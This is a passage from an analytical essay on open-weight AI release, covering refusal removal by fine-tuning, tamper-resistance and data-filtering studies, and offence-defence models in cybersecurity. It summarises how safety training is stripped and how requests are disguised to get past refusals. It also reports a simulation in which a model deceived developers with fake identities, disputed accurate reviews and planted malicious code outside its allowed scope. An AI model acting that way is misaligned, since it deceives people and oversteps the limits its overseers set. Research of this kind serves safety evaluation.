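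Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future systems that do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They begin with Friederich's argument that a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, so a few operators could use it to dominate everyone else. They object that this depends on whose aims the system serves. A system aligned with everybody's interests, including those of potential victims, would refuse to help its operator rob them. So in principle people could make AI more controllable without making it more dangerous when misused.

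They think the trade-off is real in practice. Training a model to be helpful makes it more helpful to everyone, and anyone with enough access can use the same methods to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. They quote the inventors of constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI instead of from people, as admitting that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Anthropic's automated researchers trained ten faults out of a model, and a swindler could treat refusals as another fault to remove. Companies also have little reason to build an assistant that resists its user, since few customers would pay for one.

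Alignment could work well enough for a system to carry out a long plan but not well enough for it to refuse a harmful one. Current models may already be close to this, since users regularly talk them out of their refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that much of this is speculative, and they expect misuse and misalignment to be less severe risks with today's systems than with AGI.

An optimist could still welcome a higher risk of misuse in exchange for a lower risk of AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover by a machine. Misuse depends on people's motives, what else they need to do the harm, and who is watching them. None of this would make much difference if a sufficiently powerful system set out to disempower humanity. Swindlers are familiar, and the police sometimes catch them. But somebody still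 has to stop them, and easy alignment helps with that only by giving the same obedient tools to the people who try.

### One model, released in two ways

Suppose a company has trained a model to hold convincing phone conversations. A scammer wants it to call pensioners and pretend to be a grandchild who needs money. The company could keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights.

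| What the developer may want to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | It can train the model to refuse, and filter requests and answers | It can train the model to refuse before release, but the swindler can undo this, and he needn't run any filters |
| Monitor the calls | It can look for suspicious patterns, unless it has promised its users privacy | It sees nothing |
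| Ban the swindler | It can close his account, though he may open another | It can forbid fraud in the licence, but he keeps the file |
| Patch the model | It can change the model for everyone at once | It can publish a safer version, which he has no reason to install |
| Withdraw the model | It can switch the model off | It can stop distributing the file, but existing copies still work |

The closed model's protections are weaker than they look in the table. The swindler might get around them by asking for a scene in a play about a grandson who has lost his wallet, or by splitting the job into pieces that each look innocent. But he has to keep getting past the company, which may notice the pattern after his fiftieth call and use what it learns to stop the next swindler.

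With open weights, the company can act only before it publishes. After that it can't notice the swindler, but he may still need services such as rented computers or a telephone line, and the firms that provide them could notice him.

According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), developers can do little to protect an open-weight model, while attackers have many ways to remove its safeguards. At the time, the leading developers' public documents gave little sign that they were rigorously testing what their open models could do without safeguards. This makes it important to know how well the protections inside the weights resist removal.

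### How long do refusals last?

Researchers found quite early that refusals are fragile. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even fine-tuning with no bad intent could weaken a model's safety training, though less than deliberate tampering did. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises what other teams found at about the same time. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had released in 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred examples to do the same to a model. A third removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, so the problem isn't unique to open weights. But tampering is much cheaper when the weights are public, and nobody can reverse it.

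Training a model to refuse harmful requests probably changes only its surface behaviour and leaves its knowledge intact, so a little more training can undo the refusals.

Researchers responded by looking for safeguards that survive further training, which they call tamper-resistant. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method that its inventors described as the first to hold up under rigorous testing. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts how another team repeated the tests on this method and a similar one with small changes, such as different training data or a different random starting point, and overturned the original conclusions. The same paper passes on a rule for such tests, which is to double the attacker's effort and see whether the attack succeeds more often. The rule is useful because an attacker who can make a hundred attempts can nearly always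 make a thousand, and with open weights nobody else can limit the number.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering nine kinds of tampering on 21 fairly small open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. The study scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. Tampering counted as successful only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant but much less capable model is of little use to a criminal. Under that condition, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

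This measures willingness more than competence, since a model can comply convincingly with a request and still give useless advice. But it suggests that developers who publish weights should assume someone will remove the refusals. Hossain and colleagues also cite *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which found that inventors of safeguards often reported that their safeguards withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attacked the safeguards, the best ones lasted several hundred steps.

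### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

Even if users can remove a model's refusals, its developer can find out how dangerous it would be without them. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an expert attacker who had good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

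With some extra training, the researchers easily got the model to refuse almost nothing, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do well at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. The hacking version hardly improved and stayed behind o3. Neither model could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. The hacking version failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

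According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well, so OpenAI judged that releasing the weights would add little risk, and released them.

I think this is roughly the right test because it examines the model a determined attacker could make, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends for open weights. The attacker here had OpenAI's own training methods. The researchers did not give the competing open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added. They admit that their training data was fairly limited and that better software around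 the model might have improved its performance. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, but did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

However, gpt-oss passed the test because it wasn't good enough at biology or hacking to be very dangerous, even without its refusals. A more capable model could easily fail the same test, and its developer would then have no other safeguard.

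*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on one test of practical knowledge about biological threats, the best open and closed models of the time already scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The models were much further behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They also share NTIA's worry about a long series of releases that each add little risk, so they want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

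### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI did a little of this with gpt-oss, cutting the text from several biology-related sources by about half. The cut made no obvious difference. The model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such cut. The remaining text may still have covered most of the subject.

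O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, were much stricter. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This took out about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. For some versions, a second check by a small AI model let harmless documents back in. The whole filtering process, including this check, took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

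The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The models still resisted relearning it, which made filtering more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after training. Ordinary, harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the safeguard that the researchers compared with filtering, but had no effect on the filtered models.

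It makes sense that filtering lasts longer than training a model to refuse. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, but only has to bring out the knowledge that a model trained to refuse still has.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when given one, just as an intelligent person who never studied virology can still read a paper about it. This matters because many AI agents can search the web. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, helped against supplied passages. But no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood hostile training and supplied passages together.

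Open-weight advocates partly answer this by arguing that if information is easy to find, an attacker could find it without the model. That is fair when he only needs a fact. It is less reassuring when he has the right papers but can't understand them, because capable models are good at explaining difficult papers.

Filtering training data works on knowledge but apparently not on bad habits. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, some of their models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because dangerous biology requires precise knowledge, while being rude or agreeing to a harmful request does not. If so, filtering would do very little about the swindler, whose model needs only to sound like a worried grandson when it rings pensioners. A developer could hardly remove every text in which somebody asks a relative for money. Hacking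 is probably somewhere in between, since good programmers know much of what a hacker needs to know.

Even for biology, the protection is limited. The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run a few thousand at little extra cost. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material, since the stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet worked out how good the material would need to be. Their models were also far weaker than the open models people use.

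More recent results for larger models are encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on specialised biological models, which developers usually release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses in particular, and larger models tended to be affected more. But the paper describes protecting open-weight models as "an unsolved problem in AI safety".

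In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for an unwanted subject. At intervals throughout training, they also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With their largest model, of about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo the combined method as to undo filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, and the model's general abilities barely declined, though it lost some knowledge of biology.

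In absolute terms, though, the attacker needed only about two million tokens, perhaps the length of fifteen or twenty novels and roughly a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. Filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens. This looks much worse than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about a narrow, specialised subject, which may be much harder to relearn. Neither study shows how long a filtered version of the best current open model would resist a well-funded team.

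Filtering training data is worth doing for a few specialised subjects, where it makes misuse harder and probably keeps out people with little money or skill. It also limits honest users, because a vaccine researcher who downloads the filtered model gets the same gaps as a terrorist. O'Brien and colleagues note that a closed developer could filter the model for everybody and let trusted scientists connect it to a library of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict that access to trusted scientists, because anyone can connect the model to such a library.

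### What can be said for open weights anyway?

Defenders of open release can fairly object that all this makes closed models sound safer than they are. Criminals use closed models too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that no laboratory has prevented misuse of its models, despite much effort, and they see no solution coming for the cleverly worded requests that get around refusals.

Thieves can also steal a closed model's weights, which puts them in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe security breaches, and an AI company is unlikely to be better protected than the NSA. This supports Zuckerberg's point about Chinese spies, but it is a weaker argument about everybody else, because the swindler with the telephone model can't break into a well-guarded laboratory. Keeping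 the weights private may still do a lot to hinder thousands of ordinary criminals, even if it does little against a few capable governments.

Refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not help it analyse an attack. Even if developers lift the filters for customers they trust, volunteers and people in poor countries might well be among the last to get that access.

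A more serious worry is that the developer may be the harmful user. The makers of a very capable system that does whatever they want would have enormous power, and so would a government that could coerce them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count this as a form of misuse and a good reason to hesitate before keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They also think that open weights are the form of release most vulnerable to misuse, and they don't claim to know which danger would be greater. People who most fear tyranny or terrorism can both appeal to the fact that an obedient system serves whoever controls it.

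Most users mean no harm. For every swindler who downloads a model, there are probably thousands of people who want help with their homework or accounts, and a restriction would fall on all of them. Whether that is reason enough to leave models unrestricted depends on how much damage a harmful user can do. If a swindler can only write more fraudulent letters, the benefits to everyone else could easily outweigh the harm. But if the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the benefits to a million other users wouldn't make up for one novice who succeeded.

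OpenAI's High level is meant to mark where the second kind of case begins. Wallace and colleagues think that once open models reach that level, releasing them safely will probably require new ways to stop people from retraining them for harm. They also want much more investment in technology that helps society withstand biological attacks, cyberattacks and other threats that such models make easier.

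## What must be true for defenders to win?

Suppose a capable model is public, anyone can remove its refusals, and some users mean harm. Opponents of restrictions say the rest of society will cope because it is stronger. They could mean that defenders have more people, since honest users far outnumber criminals, or more compute, as Zuckerberg says. They could also mean that defenders cover more of the possible targets, or have more time because they get a new capability first or react before the harm spreads.

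A country can have some of these advantages and lack others. Its government may own enormous computers while thousands of small clinics have nobody to install updates. The term "offence-defence balance" is also ambiguous. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that it can refer to the temptation to attack, the damage attacks do, the vulnerability of targets, or the difficulty and cost of attack and defence. For somebody deciding whether to publish a model, the damage matters most.

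### A simple model of the losses

The expected loss over a year is four numbers multiplied together:

expected loss = attempts × chance that an unopposed attempt succeeds × share that defenders fail to stop × loss per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts, of which 1,000 would succeed without any defence. If defenders stop 99 per cent of those, ten still succeed. If each does $1 million of damage, the total is $10 million, which a rich country could easily absorb. If each kills a million people, ten million die, even with the same number of attempts and equally skilled defenders.

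If publishing the weights multiplies the attempts by ten, because people who lacked the skill can now try, 10,000 would succeed if nobody stopped them. Defenders would then have to stop 99.9 per cent of these, instead of 99 per cent, to keep the number that succeed at ten. That means letting through a tenth as large a share as before. If the model also doubled each attempt's chance of working, they would have to stop 99.95 per cent.

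If attackers and defenders both get better tools, losses stay level only if the tools cut the defenders' failure rate by the same factor by which they multiply the attackers' potential successes. a16z's view that giving both sides better tools adds no new risk depends on this condition.

The formula does not include the number of honest people, so a million well-meaning users reduce the loss only if some of them stop attacks or make them less harmful.

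Real attackers would also react to the defence. Many would give up if they nearly always failed, so better defences would also reduce the number of attempts. But others would look for easier targets, and there can be many of these even when defences are strong on average. Suppose nine tenths of targets stop 99.9 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the remaining tenth stop only half. If 1,000 such attacks are spread evenly across the targets, about 51 get through. With the same defences, 500 get through if attackers learn which targets are weak and attack only those.

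*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with out-of-date defences, notes that there are more software vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Presumably, then, some weak targets are unharmed only because no criminal has got round to attacking them. A capable model on every criminal's computer would weaken that protection, and attempted attacks might rise most where defences are worst.

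The best reply is that the weak targets can use the model too. Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that society secures "the long tail of systems", meaning the many small ones that no large defender looks after, by giving people cybersecurity capabilities. A clinic's only technician could have a downloaded model check the clinic's network overnight. I think this is a better argument for open weights than the one about compute, because it addresses coverage, where the big defenders are weakest. But it depends on the technician having time to run the model and fix what it finds.

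### Compute at the point of attack

To test Zuckerberg's claim about compute, suppose an attacker has one unit of compute and defenders have 1,000, but the defenders must protect 10,000 targets that all differ from one another. If they spread their compute evenly, each target gets 0.1 units. The attacker can use his whole unit on a single target, where he has ten times as much compute as the defenders.

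Soldiers have long known this problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model an invasion in which the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and so spreads his troops evenly along the border, while the attacker masses his at a few points. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to break through. If the same rule applied to compute, which is only a guess, the defenders in the example would still lose, because the attacker has ten times their strength at the target he chooses. They would need more than 3,300 times his compute to be safe everywhere.

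The calculation changes if a fix found once protects every copy. If all 10,000 targets run the same program, the defenders can use all 1,000 units to search it for flaws and then send everyone the repair, which gives them the full 1,000 to 1 advantage. With ten different programs, the advantage would be 100 to 1 for each. So the compute claim depends mostly on how many different programs need defending, and much less on how many targets there are.

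Most real targets are somewhere in between. Two clinics may run the same operating system but have different networks, different old equipment, and different staff who can be tricked into giving away a password. Defenders can also allocate more compute to critical targets such as the power grid than to a bakery's website, which reduces the loss from the worst attacks but does not make the bakery safer. They can also move compute to a target under attack if they detect the attack soon enough.

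Some of the work of defence isn't computing. A model might find a flaw in a hospital's scanner in a minute, but somebody still has to take the scanner out of use to install the repair.

### What happens when both sides get more

If attackers and defenders both gain equally, it is natural to think that nothing much changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this is often wrong. Their second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker's effort finds A of them and the defenders' effort finds D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is then

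A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found more than all of them.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defenders each find 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defenders missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25. It falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Later, the defenders have found nearly everything, so there is little left for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

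On this account, better tools for finding flaws could make software less safe for a while and much safer in the end. This is compatible with much of what both sides say. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI might favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term, while Zuckerberg's confidence is mostly about the long run. The model doesn't give any dates, and the eventual improvement would be little comfort if software kept getting less safe for ten years first.

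More resources do help defenders here. If they always find ten times as many flaws as the attacker, his zero-days peak at 2.5, when he has found five flaws and they have found 50. Once he has found ten, they have found all 100, and he has no zero-days left. Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searching does. That would favour defenders, since a flaw both sides have found is no longer secret. This may be an argument for everybody having the same open model.

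But the model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If programmers, or their AI assistants, add flaws as fast as defenders remove them, defenders never reach the part of the curve that favours them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for this pattern. First, full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. Second, and most demanding, defenders must be able to protect every point fully if they invest enough. Third, below that level of investment, there must be gaps for attackers to exploit. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

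Missile defence probably does not meet this condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. If an attacker fires 100 missiles and the ship launches 100 interceptors that each work half the time, about 50 missiles get past. If both sides double their numbers, about 100 get past. More investment on both sides therefore leads to more damage, and the defence never catches up.

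Optimism about a given harm therefore depends on whether it is more like the software flaws or the missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work, so their result offers no reassurance about engineered diseases.

### Who gets there first

Defenders may do better if they have AI capabilities that attackers don't yet have. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the companies and governments with the most compute usually have this advantage. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This lets small groups do what only large ones could before, but the same improvements let the large ones go further. Dangerous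 abilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and spread to everybody else later.

During the interval, the leaders can use their better models defensively, such as by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Even when progress levels off and everybody's models are equally good, the leaders can run more copies of theirs. Pilz and colleagues thus give Zuckerberg's view about as much support as a theoretical argument can, but they add that the leaders' defensive advantage may fail in some fields. For example, even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

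The argument also assumes that other people can't use such a model until they can afford to train one themselves. Publishing the weights lets them use it immediately. A developer that wants defenders to have better models than attackers must keep its best weights private for a time, as Meta now does with Muse Wonder.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how much such a head start helps. It models a race over a software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it. The defender has to find it, write, test and release a repair, then wait for users to install it. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and better AI raises those chances.

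On their estimates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, these chances imply that an attacker needs about 39 weeks on average and a defender needs about 35 to release a repair. For Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, the attacker needs about seven weeks and the defender about ten. Both are several times faster, but the attacker now finishes first, partly because the attacker's work has fewer steps and partly because the newer model improved most at building exploits. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the repair, and the AI doesn't shorten that at all.

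When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks in the model rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders' overall position hardly changed. When only the defenders had Mythos and the attackers remained one generation behind, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defenders' losses were more than a quarter smaller. The gap between the two sides protected the defenders. Withholding the model from everyone didn't create a gap either, so these results don't support a general ban.

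In the main version, where attackers and defenders race over two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. With one flaw it was 12 weeks. Neither figure should be taken as a recommendation, because Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances by asking a language model to play five security experts and estimate them from test results, and they chose the penalty for delaying a release themselves. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, since it held in at least 80 per cent of the cases they tried for every change of model. But they assume that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere during the head start.

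### Whom a delay holds back

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. Attackers may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, copy the model by training another on its answers, or use a foreign model that is nearly as good. A head start works only if the defenders who get the model early put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

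μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years.

Suppose defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year head start then works about 11 per cent of the time, and an endless one would barely improve on that, because the attackers nearly always get there first. If defenders instead take about five months and attackers about a year, the same head start works about 70 per cent of the time. So the length of the head start that a government or company announces matters less than how quickly defenders use it.

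This also gives supporters of open weights a good argument. If a hostile state can find a substitute in weeks, and a volunteer who maintains free software has no other way to get such a model, withholding it mainly delays the volunteer. Commey proves that, under his assumptions, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders get whenever the attackers find substitutes faster.

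He adds that a second group of attackers is numerous but has little money or skill. They have no other access to the model, so they gain nearly all of what it offers on the day of its release. Publication can therefore narrow the gap between a hostile state and a volunteer while greatly increasing the number of people able to do harm. In the loss model, it may add many crude attempts while having little effect on the most skilled ones.

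In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked the same kind of question about publishing AI research. In Commey's summary, the answer depends on such things as whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place. Both questions are still the right ones to ask about weights, and the answers differ by field.

Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start followed by release in 31 per cent, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18 per cent, and releasing it with almost no restrictions in 7 per cent. Advocates of open weights could welcome this result. The safeguards are useful even though experts can remove them, because they deter casual users.

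But the percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, and they shifted a lot when he widened or narrowed them. The pattern is more informative. Developer control was best in 2.5 per cent of cases where misuse by unskilled people was mildest, and in 38 per cent where it was most severe. Release with safeguards did much better when each additional defender contributed more. Commey also leaves the cost of a catastrophe for users of his model to supply, so his results cannot show that releasing an AI model with catastrophic uses is safe.

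### When one success is too many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, since any bright physics student might have worked it out, and they could hardly have confiscated all the glass. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed.

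Bostrom's argument depends on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Even if the other 99.99 per cent of humanity is horrified by them, one of them is enough to destroy a city. He adds that a more destructive weapon can endanger civilisation even if it is harder to make.

The loss model gives the same result with far fewer attackers. Suppose only 100 people in the world make an attempt each year, one in ten attempts would succeed if unopposed, and defenders stop 99 per cent of those. One attack would still succeed about every ten years. If each success kills a million people, that is intolerable, even though defenders outnumber attackers by tens of millions to one and stop nearly every attack. If a published model raised the number of attempts to 1,000 a year, there would be one such disaster a year.

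Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology is waiting to be invented, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that none is. He says the danger could end if some new technology makes it "reasonably affordable" to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. This is close to the meaning of "defence-dominant", which is that defenders can limit losses at a cost they can bear.

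If no such protection were available, Bostrom thinks that preventing disaster would take policing and surveillance far beyond anything in history. This should worry libertarians most, because anyone who wants both freely available technology and a government that leaves people alone needs affordable defences. The alternative Bostrom describes is roughly the totalitarian state that Andreessen warns against.

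### Which harms suit defenders

Defenders are best placed when one repair protects everybody and reaches them quickly, as when a web browser updates itself to fix a flaw. They also do well when attacks must pass through a place they control, as stolen money passes through a bank, and when each successful attack does little enough damage that they can learn from it before the next. Banks have more or less all of these advantages against card fraud, and they tolerate the fraud that still occurs.

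A small clinic with an unusual mix of old machines is harder to defend, because a fix designed for someone else's systems may not work there. Phone scams are also harder to stop, because each pensioner has to recognise for herself that the caller isn't her grandson, unless the phone company can intervene. These losses are painful, but they happen one at a time, so society can improve its defences after the early ones.

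Infectious disease gives defenders nearly all of these disadvantages at once. The attacker needn't do anything after the first infections, defenders have to reach people one at a time, and a single successful attack may do enormous harm before a vaccine arrives.

It can also be hard to help defenders without helping attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a tool for finding software flaws will work for criminals as well as for the software's owners, and that work on defences can shift the balance unpredictably. Such a tool is still worth having for a particular piece of software if its owners can repair it faster than criminals can exploit it.

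Defenders can beat attackers who outnumber them if they repair flaws before the attackers exploit them. One programmer who maintains a piece of free software might defeat hundreds of criminals using the same model by finding a flaw and, within two days, sending out a repair that installs itself on a million machines. But if a technician had to visit each machine to install the repair, even a million honest owners with their own copies of the model could still be unprotected when the criminals attacked.

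## Does the evidence from cybersecurity favour defenders?

Opponents of restriction have their strongest case in software, where one patch can protect millions of machines and most attacks do limited damage. Researchers have also tested AI extensively on hacking, so we can compare the theory with plenty of evidence.

### What openness has done for software

Zuckerberg's precedent for open AI is open-source software, and it is a sensible one. Anyone can inspect the code, report flaws and often write the fixes, and a company that depends on a program can check it without relying on a seller's claims. Makers of industrial equipment also routinely build small open-source packages into their devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a volunteer who fixes one package may be helping to protect a water plant.

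But someone has to inspect the code, and contributors aren't always honest. XZ Utils is a small tool included in several versions of the Linux operating system. In early 2024, a person using the name Jia Tan, who had done useful work on the tool for a long time, tried to plant a backdoor, or secret way in. Open-source projects had traditionally assumed that contributors mean well, as Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) points out. An engineer who was puzzled by slow logins found the backdoor before it had spread widely. Supporters of open source can fairly count this as a success, though it depended on luck.

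AI may make such attacks much easier. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in a simulation with its filters against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. These are supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although the targets were outside the scope of the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

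Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

Much of this is a steering problem, but a criminal with a similar model without filters could ask it for the attack directly. Jia Tan was one helpful stranger on one project, whereas a model could pose as dozens of such strangers, and the maintainers who have to judge them are often unpaid. Maintainers can also use AI to review contributions, but in AISI's simulation the attacker disputed accurate reviews.

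### AI that finds and repairs flaws

The best evidence for the optimists comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Entrants had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025.

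In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems together found 54 (86 per cent) of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so older accounts have lower percentages. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. The finalists submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 on each task. A hospital running just one of these systems should expect to find fewer flaws than all seven did together.

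The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. DARPA then offered prizes for using the systems on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Linux and SQLite are among the most widely used free programs, so finding new flaws in them is impressive. But years of public inspection had missed those flaws, which weakens Zuckerberg's precedent a little.

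DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as far cheaper to run than the leading laboratories' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, warned that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 having Claude search its code and learn very little. He has an interest in saying so, but it seems right that useful defensive tools can be both open and cheap. The contest supports the case for open weights less well. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 of credit for their models, so the published software could draw on models that stayed on their developers' servers.

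The laboratories have since begun giving their strongest hacking models to defenders first. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that with the latest models the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, was more guarded. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that he expects AI to make flaws easier and cheaper to exploit, but thinks the longer-term effect could be positive if software suppliers use the same tools.

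This is close to the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe derived, in which better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. The later stage arrives when defenders have found nearly every flaw, and the most ambitious way to reach it is to prove mathematically that code is secure. A programmer specifies exactly what a program must and must not do, then writes a computer-checkable proof that the program always complies. If the proof is sound, the program has none of the kinds of flaw it covers, so even a thousand times more compute would not help an attacker find one.

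People have so far formally verified mainly small, critical programs, because writing the proofs usually takes far longer than writing the code. AI that is good at mathematics could change that, so Zuckerberg's hope that superintelligence will make most of the world's software verifiably secure is reasonable for the long run. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions. It doesn't stop a receptionist from giving her password to a plausible caller, or protect a hospital that still runs an old, unverified program.

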